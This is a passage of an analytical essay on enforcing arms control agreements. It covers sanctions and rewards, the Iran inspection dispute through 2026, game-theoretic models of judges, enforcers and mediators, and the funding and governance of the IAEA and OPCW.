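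If Miller is right, sanctions are better at deterring a breach than at reversing one. In that case, how well a penalty has worked after violations is a poor guide to its value in the formula, where F matters because a government expects it before deciding whether to cheat. The same evidence is less reassuring about great powers, which depend less on others and can retaliate.

Suspending benefits is easier than imposing sanctions, because the punisher only has to stop giving something. The IAEA's statute allows its board to withdraw technical assistance and ask for the return of materials. The board can also recommend that the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, suspend a state's membership rights. For most governments, these losses probably don't outweigh the attraction of a bomb, and a state that has already learned how to run a reactor keeps that knowledge after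 the assistance ends.

Automatic sanctions deal with the veto by making it block relief from sanctions instead of their imposition. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any remaining party could report that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves.

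This makes a penalty more certain, which in the running example lowers the detection rate needed from 26% to 22%. But somebody still has to start the process, and governments have to apply the sanctions once they return. The threat is also hard to use twice, because the mechanism can only restore the old sanctions. Once they are back, the offender must face a new threat or have a way to get them lifted.

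Military force, unlike sanctions, can destroy the equipment needed for a breakout, but it can also start a war and drive out the inspectors. If bombing reduced the chance of detecting the next breakout from 32% to 10%, F would have to be 4.8 to keep the same deterrence in the running example, almost twice the value of mutual restraint. Force may still delay a breakout, and an attacker may think the delay is worth the loss of information, but the attacker would then have less evidence for judging the remaining danger.

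### Rewards for restraint

A reward can deter cheating in the same way as a penalty. Suppose that a government receives W while it appears to comply and loses it if caught. A cheat who escapes detection keeps the reward, so compliance is at least as good if

C + W ≥ pR + (1 − p)(T + W), which rearranges to p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + W).

This is the penalty formula with W in place of F, so a reward of 1 also lowers the detection needed to about 22%. A reward also makes the agreement more attractive to join, which a penalty never does. But only one of the 234 agreements in Koremenos's sample offers rewards, and six promise assistance to members that have trouble complying. Rewards may be rare partly because paying a country to give up a weapons program encourages others to start one.

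Technology can serve as the reward. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader in a race shares some of its knowledge and the laggard refrains from research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it. The leader can expect to finish first, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out untested technology.

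In a numerical example from *The IAEA Solution*, the bargain works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader. If the lead is three or more, the leader thinks its chances in a race are good enough and stops sharing. An inspectorate could tell each side whether the other was keeping its promise, but better monitoring would not make the bargain work in either of these cases.

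The historical model for this bargain has a mixed reputation. *The IAEA Solution* reports that about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons but only nine have, and that civilian assistance seems to have helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them. Alliances and security guarantees probably account for some of this restraint. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* reports a lively dispute over whether the system has done more harm than good, since shared civilian technology may also help a state build a bomb. A government that breaks the deal loses future assistance but can use what it has already learned to race faster.

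### Iran from sanctions to war

Iran has gone through every stage from suspicion to punishment, some of them twice. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. Iran responded by ending some extra inspections it had allowed voluntarily. The Council then ordered Iran to stop certain activities and cooperate, and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

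Iran continued to enrich uranium under these sanctions. In the 2015 deal it accepted tight limits on enrichment and much closer inspections, and the Council suspended the sanctions in return. The penalties at first reduced monitoring, but the offer to lift them later helped to extend it. It is hard to say how much of this Iran would have accepted without the pressure, or without the offer to ease it.

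The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and cut back inspectors' access in 2021. Complying no longer brought Iran the economic benefits it had expected, so it had less to lose by being caught.

A second case was developing over traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons program that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* says the board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with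 first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States joined the 12-day war.

An attack on that scale takes more than a day to prepare, so the board's vote can hardly have caused it, and the board had not authorized one. But a government that sees an attack the day after a finding has reason to fear the next finding. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has criticized Iran for boasting that it had everything needed for a bomb while denying that it wanted one. But in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, he does not endorse the American and Israeli claims that a breakout was imminent.

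The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, but they also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the agency under a new law in late June 2025, which ended the agency's access. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Inspectors had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

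Britain, France and Germany started the automatic return of sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Their power to do so was due to expire that October. Russia and China denied that the step was valid but could not veto it, and the sanctions came back in late September. Earlier that month Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed in Cairo on steps toward resuming inspections, but after the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said that the agreement no longer applied.

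The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Grossi told the board that June (IAEA, 2026) that the agency had stopped all its field checks in Iran in February because of the war and had since resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant. It had also lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where nuclear material is. The missing material includes about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Under its guidelines, the agency should check such material every month. Grossi has said that this amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

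On September 9, 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral came 15 months after the finding of June 2025, a long delay for material that needs monthly checks. The Council met in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. The old UN sanctions were already back in force, so the Council could no longer threaten to restore them, which was the penalty it had prepared in advance.

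### The dispute over access

Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites. Its atomic energy chief demanded an agreed procedure for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. In September its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". By November Iran was refusing even to discuss the inspectors' return while the American president threatened further strikes on its nuclear facilities.

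Iran also fears what inspectors might reveal. The Associated Press reports that Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential. The transparency–security trade-off is unusually severe here, because a list of where the enriched uranium is stored would reassure the agency but could also be used to choose targets. The penetration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq gives Iran some reason to doubt that the list would stay secret.

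The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject these reasons. At the board's meeting on November 19, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors from the sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports their complaint that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Najafi replied at the November meeting that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

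The attacks explain much of the loss of access since June 2025, but not the board's finding of June 12, which came before the first strike and concerned years of unanswered questions. Iran has also refused to give updated written reports on its nuclear material, though these would not require anyone to visit a damaged building. The Western reply that inspectors can physically reach the sites doesn't address the fear that their findings would guide another attack.

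A penalty deters only if a government can avoid it by complying. If Iran expects to be bombed whether or not it admits inspectors, the penalty falls on both choices and F drops out of the formula. The detection probability needed to deter then rises back to 32%, at a time when the agency sees almost nothing. If access would make an attack more likely, the threat of force becomes a reason to refuse inspectors. Iran's critics would answer that its refusal sustains the suspicion, and that accepting that refusal would teach other governments that they can escape inspection by claiming to be in danger.

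Each side wants the other to move first. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, while the four Western governments want access now because they consider it an existing duty. By moving first, Iran would end the uncertainty about its stockpile before it had any assurance against attack, while the United States would have to ease pressure without knowing where the uranium was. The agency has urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Exchanging concessions in small steps would reduce what either side could lose by going first, but the first reports on the stockpile would still be the most useful to an attacker.

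## What makes the enforcer do its job

A penalty deters only if someone carries it out, and the enforcer has its own interests. Rivals who distrust each other enough to want an enforcer have no obvious reason to trust it, since it may take bribes, favor a friend or find punishment too burdensome. A second enforcer could watch the first, but it would need watching too. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traces this regress to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards.

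Hurwicz argues that the chain of guards watching guards often ends after a few steps. Some rules need no human guard. In a parking lot, for example, spikes can slash the tires of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction and powerful enough to discipline those below them. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members passed a share of their bribes up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials ran a sting operation that advanced their own careers. Guards can also form a circle, in which the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

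Two rival great powers have no common electorate to hold an enforcer to account, so an arms agreement between them depends more heavily on the enforcer's own incentives. Economists have studied these incentives most closely in models of trade and of communities that police themselves.

### A judge with no police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models medieval merchants who never meet the same partner twice. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If merchants can't learn how a partner has behaved before, everyone cheats, because cheating doesn't affect their later trades. If they all knew each other's histories, they could refuse to deal with cheats, but keeping everyone that well informed would be very hard in a large community.

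The model adds a judge who keeps records and hears complaints but cannot make anyone pay. In this example, an honest trade earns each merchant 1, cheating an honest partner earns 2, and a failed trade earns nothing. Asking the judge about a partner costs 0.2, and complaining costs 0.5. The judge orders a cheat to pay 2, but half is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives 1. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

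| Step | Why it pays |
|---|---|
| Ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment | Only those who ask may complain later, so a merchant who doesn't ask invites cheating and earns 0 instead of 0.8 |
| Trade honestly | Cheating earns 1 more but leads to a payment that costs 2 |
| Complain if cheated | The complaint costs 0.5 and brings in 1 |
| Pay the judgment | Paying costs 2, while refusing forfeits future trade worth 7.2 |
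| Refuse to trade with anyone who has not paid | A merchant with an unpaid judgment has nothing more to lose and will cheat |

The size of the payment matters. If F is what it costs the cheat, G is the extra profit from cheating and q is the cost of asking, the system works when

G ≤ F ≤ δ(1 − q)/(1 − δ),

provided that the victim also receives at least the cost of complaining. In the example, F can be anything from 1 to 7.2. A smaller payment would not deter cheating, and a cheat would refuse to pay a larger one. Victims would then stop complaining, and the judge would have nothing to record.

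Almendares (2025), reviewing the model in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses how little information the system requires. Traders need to know only whether a partner has unpaid judgments, not the partner's history. When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody complains or pays damages, and the only running cost is the 0.2 for each inquiry. Almendares sees a parallel in international law, where courts also often lack the means to enforce their decisions.

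Milgrom and colleagues consider a dishonest judge who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant pays a bribe. The threat can fail if merchants expect that paying once will lead to endless further demands. A merchant who pays then has no profitable future in the market and might as well cheat the next partner, which earns 1.8 after the inquiry fee. Refusing means missing one trade but keeping future trade worth 7.2. So merchants refuse, and the judge loses a fee without collecting a bribe.

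This protection is weaker than the rest of the system. In the most demanding case listed by Milgrom and colleagues, cheating earns seven times the profit of an honest trade, and asking the judge about a trading partner costs a third of that profit. An honest judge can still keep order when the discount factor δ is 0.9. But a merchant facing extortion could gain about 6.7 times the honest profit by paying a small bribe and cheating once, compared with 6.0 times by refusing. By their formula, the judge could therefore extort up to about 0.67 of the profit from one honest trade.

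The harder problem of a debtor who bribes the judge to hide a real judgment remains open. In the first example, the debtor could gain 1.8 by cheating one more partner, while the two merchants' fees for that trade total only 0.4, so a bribe could easily leave both the debtor and the judge better off.

The same temptation arises in the running example of an arms agreement. A country that breaks out gains 2.2 (T − R) if the inspector stays silent, while in Gan's model the two countries together initially pay only 1.72 for the whole inspectorate.

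### The courts of Champagne

Milgrom and colleagues drew on the fairs of Champagne, the center of European trade in the 13th century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that the fairs had no private judges, although economists have often cited them as proof that long-distance commerce can flourish without a state to enforce contracts.

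The "fair-wardens" who heard merchants' disputes were officials of the counts of Champagne, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also take cases to the courts of the fair towns or the church. Edwards and Ogilvie think competition among the courts encouraged impartial judgments, since courts earned fees from the merchants who chose them. One priory's court had jurisdiction over a fair for only a week each year, and it was so popular that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day of that week.

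The objection refutes the claim that the fairs managed without public courts, but it is less damaging to the model's logic. Milgrom and colleagues called the model a stylization and acknowledged that the fairs jailed cheats. They were mainly interested in merchants who had already gone home, against whom the public courts were weak. After about 1260, the wardens could write to a debtor's home city and threaten to exclude its merchants from the fairs. But the authorities in London put the wardens off for seven years, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

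Edwards and Ogilvie find no sign that the wardens used such bans to enforce ordinary contracts before 1260, although the fairs had flourished for 80 years by then. They suggest that a debtor who fled could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and that most merchants valued future business at the fairs too much to do so. The same incentive makes merchants pay in the model, but at the fairs it worked alongside courts that could seize property.

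The fairs also show what can happen when an enforcer's interests change. The counts earned large revenues from the fairs and had no powerful local merchants to favor, so they gained by treating all visitors alike. In 1285 Champagne passed to the king of France, who had other aims. In 1291 the crown arrested Italian merchants and released them only for large payments. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Flemings who could not pay their debts because the crown had taken their property were then barred from the fairs until they paid.

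Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy for this initial collapse and wider European wars for making it permanent. The merchants punished the crown by taking their business elsewhere, but the king evidently cared more about other things. Similarly, a great power may enforce an arms agreement fairly until it has a more important quarrel with one of the parties.

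### When two rivals replace a marketplace

Some of the merchants' system could work between states. Suppose a country caught breaking an arms agreement can restore the agreement by paying a fine. With the running example's payoffs and a δ of 0.8, renewed restraint is worth 1.5 × 0.8/0.2, or 6.0, to the country, so it would willingly pay up to that amount. If inspectors catch 32% of breaches, a fine of about 2.2 is enough to deter one, and the country would pay that without anyone having to seize its assets.

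A government that expects a breakout to be decisive would ignore the fine, because it would no longer need its rival's restraint. A public record of the breach would also deter a great power with only one rival less than an unpaid judgment deters a merchant, because the merchant loses every potential partner and the great power loses only the rival it cheated. The record would be a stronger deterrent if other countries also used it to decide whom to supply or cooperate with.

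### Giving the punisher a reason to punish

The judge in the merchants' system never has to harm anyone. Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, and in *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask why anyone would do it. In their model, several producers can each make an effort that benefits everyone else. An enforcer shares in the benefits without producing anything, and can spend effort to harm a producer who shirks.

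The enforcer punishes because the producers will stop cooperating for good if it doesn't. Let k be the number of producers, x the effort each makes and f(x) the benefit that this effort brings to each other person. Punishing costs the enforcer y once, while a collapse would cost it the benefits of cooperation in every later period. The most it is willing to spend is therefore

y = kf(x) × δ/(1 − δ).

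That spending inflicts harm g(y) on the shirker, and producers cooperate as long as the effort they would save by shirking is no greater than this harm.

When the other producers respond to shirking by withdrawing their cooperation, they take away the enforcer's reward for punishing the shirker, so the enforcer will spend less on punishment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that whether the other producers should also punish depends on how effective the enforcer is. If each unit of the enforcer's effort does at least one unit of harm, the best arrangement is a single punishment by the enforcer, after which everyone immediately cooperates again. If its effort does less harm than that, the group does better by adding some punishment of its own.

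The table applies their formulas to three impatient people (δ = 0.2), where the benefit of an effort equals its square root. In the middle columns, one of the three becomes the enforcer. "Added repentance" means that the other producer also withholds cooperation for one period while the shirker keeps working.

| Harm per unit of the enforcer's effort | Effort sustained by one punishment | Effort sustained with added repentance | Effort sustained with no enforcer |
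|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the group does best if all three keep producing and threaten to stop if anyone shirks, because a weak enforcer adds less than it would have produced by working. This comparison matters less when the enforcer is an outsider who would not have produced anyway. Larger or more patient groups gain more from an enforcer, because the enforcer then has more to lose from a collapse.

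Leaving punishment to an enforcer also makes accidents less dangerous, which rivals who fear false alarms have reason to value. If a group abandons cooperation whenever anyone shirks, one mistake ends it. With an effective enforcer, cooperation ends only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each has a 5% chance of a mistake, the chance of collapse falls from 5% to 0.25%.

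The earlier conclusion that a resumed race plus a penalty deters a breakout better than either alone needs qualifying, because in the model a longer race gives the enforcer less reason to impose the penalty. Suppose that a third country gains 0.5 in every period in which the two rivals show restraint, and that imposing sanctions on a cheat would cost it 1.0 in lost trade. At a δ of 0.8, future restraint is worth 2.0 to the third country, so it is willing to impose sanctions if this is the only way to save the agreement. If the rivals would race for three periods before returning to restraint, that value falls to about 1.02, barely more than the cost of sanctions. With four periods of racing it falls to 0.82, and the third country would rather keep its trade. If the race would resume permanently, the third country would gain nothing by imposing sanctions.

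The rivals therefore have to choose how much to rely on outside penalties and how much on the victim racing in response. An outside penalty followed by a quick return to restraint works well for a limited breach that does little lasting harm. After a serious breakout, the victim can't safely wait, so it has to race, and an outsider who would have punished the cheat to save the agreement may no longer do so.

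### Who disciplines the top level

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that real enforcers form a hierarchy in which each level punishes negligence in the level below, so one police officer's failure to act doesn't make cooperation collapse. Only the top level has to be kept in line by the community's threat to stop cooperating. They think the same threat could stop enforcers from using their power to seize people's property, if everyone can observe such abuse as easily as a failure to punish.

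In arms control, the top level usually consists of governments, some of which can veto action against themselves, so the community that should discipline them is largely made up of the states under inspection. Suppose an enforcer ignores a breach by one of two rivals. The victim can threaten to end the agreement, but it would also lose 1.5 per period by doing so. Both rivals might be better off replacing the enforcer, but they would have to agree on a successor, and the country that escaped punishment has a strong incentive to keep the current one.

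Having only two clients also exposes the enforcer to pressure. A judge at a fair who offends one merchant in a hundred loses about 1% of the business, but an inspectorate for two rivals loses its access, and probably its budget, if either withdraws. Suppose reporting a breach carries a 60% chance that the offender will withdraw and the inspectorate will close. Staying silent carries a 30% chance that the victim will discover both the breach and the cover-up, which would also close the inspectorate. Inspectors who care only about keeping their jobs will therefore stay silent.

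Inspectors can be captured in this way without taking a bribe or even thinking of themselves as corrupt. They can ask for more evidence, give the offender more time or describe a breach as a misunderstanding. Staff on loan from national governments have a further reason for caution if their next job depends on that government. In Hurwicz's example, ambition helped to expose corruption because the officials who ran the sting could expect a promotion for it. Ambition would instead discourage an inspector from reporting findings that embarrass a future employer.

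Hurwicz's circle of guards offers a partial remedy. The inspectorate watches the rivals, and each rival uses its own satellites and spies to check what the inspectorate reports about the other. If this raises the chance of exposing a cover-up from 30% to more than 60%, the inspectors in the example do better by reporting the breach. But a government without good intelligence can't make these checks, and secret evidence may not persuade anyone else. Hurwicz also simply assumes that being watched keeps each guard honest.

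### Believing a partisan

A capable and willing enforcer still has to be believed. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a mediator can sometimes be more convincing if it favors the side it is talking to, although governments usually look for a neutral party.

The problem arises when a mediator advises one side to concede because the other is ready to fight. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would go to war. The Argentine leader replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it had been false. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, Russia warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was on Serbia's side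 and did not want it to give up more than necessary. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

A neutral mediator who only wants peace has the same problem as Haig. In Kydd's illustrative example, one country holds 60% of a disputed territory and would have a 40% chance of winning a war over it. It thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent would rather fight than accept the present division. The mediator has information, which is right 60% of the time, that the opponent is bluffing. If the mediator says so and the country believes it, the country offers half the territory, and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator falsely says that the opponent is ready to fight, the country offers 58%, and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

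A mediator who cares only about peace would therefore lie, and the country knows this and ignores the advice. By Kydd's formulas, the mediator is credible only if it values the country's share of the territory about 78% to 138% as much as the country does, assuming that war would harm them equally. A mediator that values the share less than this would exaggerate the opponent's resolve in order to get a deal, while one that values it more would play down a real danger to discourage concessions.

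Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 that found that challengers did worse when the mediator was their own ally. The model predicts this, since the challenger would believe its ally's advice to concede. But many of these mediators were great powers, which could have used threats or rewards instead of information. Suitable mediators may also be rare, because a country's friends often know less about its opponents than the opponents' own friends do.

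An inspectorate's main job is instead to assure each government that the other will not exploit its restraint. Kydd (2005) models this problem in *The Honest Broker* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about bias. A mediator that would like to see one side exploit the other has reason to vouch for that side even when it plans to cheat, and a mediator that only wants cooperation would vouch for everybody. In a single encounter, a mediator is credible only if it would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploit the other.

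Suppose that an inspectorate gains 1 if both rivals restrain, loses 1 if one restrains while the other cheats, and gets nothing if both race. If one side is certain to comply, the inspectorate will vouch for the other only when it thinks compliance is more likely than not. Now suppose that the inspectorate keeps its staff and budget as long as the agreement formally survives, so that even a secretly violated agreement is worth 0.5 to it rather than -1. It then gains by vouching even for a country it believes is cheating, so an inspectorate whose income stops when the agreement ends has the wrong incentives.

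The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. A government's friend may be the best person to warn it that its rival really would resume the race after a breach, but would be a poor witness to that government's own good behavior. Kydd also points out that scholars who disagree about bias often define it differently. Some call a mediator neutral if it prefers a compromise to either side's demands, while in the 2003 model a neutral mediator doesn't care about the terms at all. An inspectorate that dislikes cheating by either side is neutral in the first sense but not the second.

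Repeated dealings make some bias tolerable. A mediator that expects to work with the same parties again will lose their trust if it gives a false assurance, and Kydd finds that this can keep a mildly biased mediator honest, though a strongly biased one will still lie. The threat of lost trust is also weakest when a single false assurance could be enough to hide a decisive breakout, which is when rivals most need that threat to work.

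## What an enforcement body costs and who pays

An inspectorate depends on governments for both money and access. Money is probably the smallest burden on them. They also have to spend years building the inspectorate, agree on who controls it, and give up some freedom to act. Every government that benefits from enforcement would rather leave these burdens to others.

### The price of inspection

The IAEA has 180 member states and an operating budget of €436.1 million for 2026. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) assigns 39% of this, or €171.4 million, to nuclear verification. Most of the rest pays for administration and for work on nuclear power, safety, medicine and farming. Salaries and benefits take up 74% of the operating budget, so budget cuts soon lead to staff cuts.

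In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. At the current budget, each activity costs roughly €57,000, including laboratories, equipment and headquarters staff. In The Korea Times article *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann put the number of inspectors at about 800. That seems too high for people who regularly visit plants, because the agency's head of safeguards told NEI Magazine that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which would be only about 18 days each. The figure probably covers most of the safeguards staff, including perhaps 300 inspectors.

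The bodies that verify the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests are smaller.

| Body | Yearly budget | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (verification only) | €171 million | Nuclear material in about 190 states |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | €83 million | Destruction of chemical weapons, and chemical plants that could make them |
| Preparatory commission for the test-ban treaty | About $130 million | Signs of nuclear explosions, through a worldwide network of sensors |

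The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (2025) estimated in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* that governments spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. The IAEA's verification budget would cover less than 40 minutes of that spending, and all three budgets together would cover about an hour and twenty minutes. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of verification, because the inspectorates cover only a few kinds of weapon and benefit from satellites and intelligence that governments pay for separately. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be tiny compared with the cost of an arms race.

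### Who pays late

The inspectorates still run short of money. Carlson and Tilemann report that the United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's budget, roughly $250 million a year, and that both increasingly pay late. The two countries spend that much on their armed forces in under two hours. In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

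Some of the American delay comes from accounting. Since the 1980s the United States has paid many of its dues to international organizations late in the calendar year, from a budget that starts in October. But Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities. The agency's only sanction is to take away the vote of a member more than two years in arrears, so a country can stay a year behind indefinitely without penalty.

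The EU supports raising the agency's cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. If every other member paid in January and the United States and China paid nothing, the agency would run out of money in the second half of July, and the reserve would keep it running for only one more month.

Members have also agreed to hold the budget at the same number of euros in 2026 and 2027. The agency had expected to need 3.8% more each year to keep up with its costs, so by 2027 the budget will buy about 7% less than in 2025. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing. The agency lists €159.4 million of operational work for 2026 that its regular budget doesn't cover, including €40.2 million of verification, almost a fifth of the verification work it has planned.

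Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. A government can hold down the shared budget and pay extra for the programs it cares about. Carlson and Tilemann think this may give donors too much influence and make the agency less neutral. The risk seems greatest for an inspectorate that serves two rival governments, since either could underfund the work on its own conduct.

The chemical weapons body is in worse financial trouble. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that it lacked a quarter of its annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid what it owed. Its director-general told staff that it would pause operations in December, and it may have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. Inspectors may therefore lose their funding just as they have gained access there. *Chemical Security Is National Security*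 (Koblentz, 2026) explains that, after years in which the Assad government concealed and used chemical weapons, Syria's new government is helping to clear up what remains.

### Years of preparation

Seismologists spent two decades preparing to verify a nuclear test ban before governments signed one. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic records. The group kept working after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke off their own test-ban talks in 1980. In worldwide trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995, national stations sent data to shared centers for analysis. When full negotiations began in 1994, governments had a tested design to work from, and they concluded the treaty in 1996.

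Other inspections took much less time to arrange.

| Inspections | Talks or technical work before the agreement | From agreement to first inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 20 years (1976–1996) | None after 30 years |
| Chemical weapons | 13 years (1980–1993) | 4 years |
| IAEA safeguards | 3 years (1953–1956) | About 6 years |
| INF Treaty | 7 years (1980–1987) | 7 months |
| Iraq after the Gulf War | A few weeks (1991) | 6 weeks |

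The test-ban treaty's sensors already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

The two fastest cases needed no new international civil service. Each side used its own officers under the INF Treaty, and the inspections imposed on Iraq relied on existing agencies and borrowed experts. Neither arrangement produced a neutral body that both sides trusted.

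A delay of four to six years could be too long for a fast-moving technology. In Gan's example, growing computing power ends support for a pause after about 19 months, before an inspectorate built at the pace of the OPCW would have inspected any site. Rivals might avoid this delay by testing verification methods together before they agree on what to limit, as the Geneva seismologists did. This work costs little and doesn't commit them to an agreement. But it may not produce an agreement sooner, because the test ban also had to wait for the Cold War to end.

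### Bargaining over control

Governments that agree on the need for an inspectorate can still disagree about who runs it. Members of the OPCW traditionally decide by consensus. According to China Daily (2025), a Chinese official complained in November 2025 that members increasingly vote instead. Consensus gives each member something close to a veto, while voting lets a majority overrule a violator and its allies. In 2021, members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights despite Russia's objections. A state that expects to be in the minority has good reason to prefer consensus, even if it never intends to cheat.

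The IAEA's board reserves some of its seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. When the board designated these members in June 2026, the EU merely "took note" of the decision. In 1999 members approved an amendment that would enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, but two-thirds of them must ratify it, and it has stalled. Even bookkeeping reforms can stall. Another 1999 amendment would let the agency adopt two-year budgets, but by July 2023 only 61 of 178 members had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025* (2024).

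Disputes over staff can damage trust in the institution. In November 2026 Grossi chose Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, to run the IAEA's nuclear energy department. Ukraine had imposed sanctions on Ferapontov in 2023 over Russian efforts to legitimize the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Ukraine demanded a reversal and the EU expressed regret (Digges, 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*).

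Grossi replied that appointing someone does not reward their country, and that international officials must act independently of their governments. He also pointed out that a Russian had held the post before. That weakens his first argument, because a post that passes from one Russian to another looks like a national entitlement. The department has no responsibility for safeguards, so the appointment doesn't put Ferapontov in charge of inspections. Ukraine may still find it harder to accept the agency as neutral at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, which its staff monitor.

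Members also disagree about how broad an organization's mission should be. Many developing countries joined the IAEA partly for help with medicine, farming and energy. The G77, the main group of developing countries, complains that both the regular budget and the fund for technical cooperation are too small (G77, 2026). At the chemical weapons body, the United States supports a budget without growth that advances the organization's "core mission" (*Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). A narrow mission is cheaper, but it gives states that don't feel threatened by the weapons less reason to join or pay.

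The race continues while the rivals bargain, and in the running example each of them loses 1.5 for every period of delay. A government would do better to concede a point worth 1 than to argue over it for even one period, although each may hope that the other will concede first.

### Giving up freedom of action

Besides losing the option to cheat, a state that accepts an enforcer lets outsiders judge its conduct and may have to keep to limits that no longer suit it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call such losses sovereignty costs and expect them to be especially high in national security.

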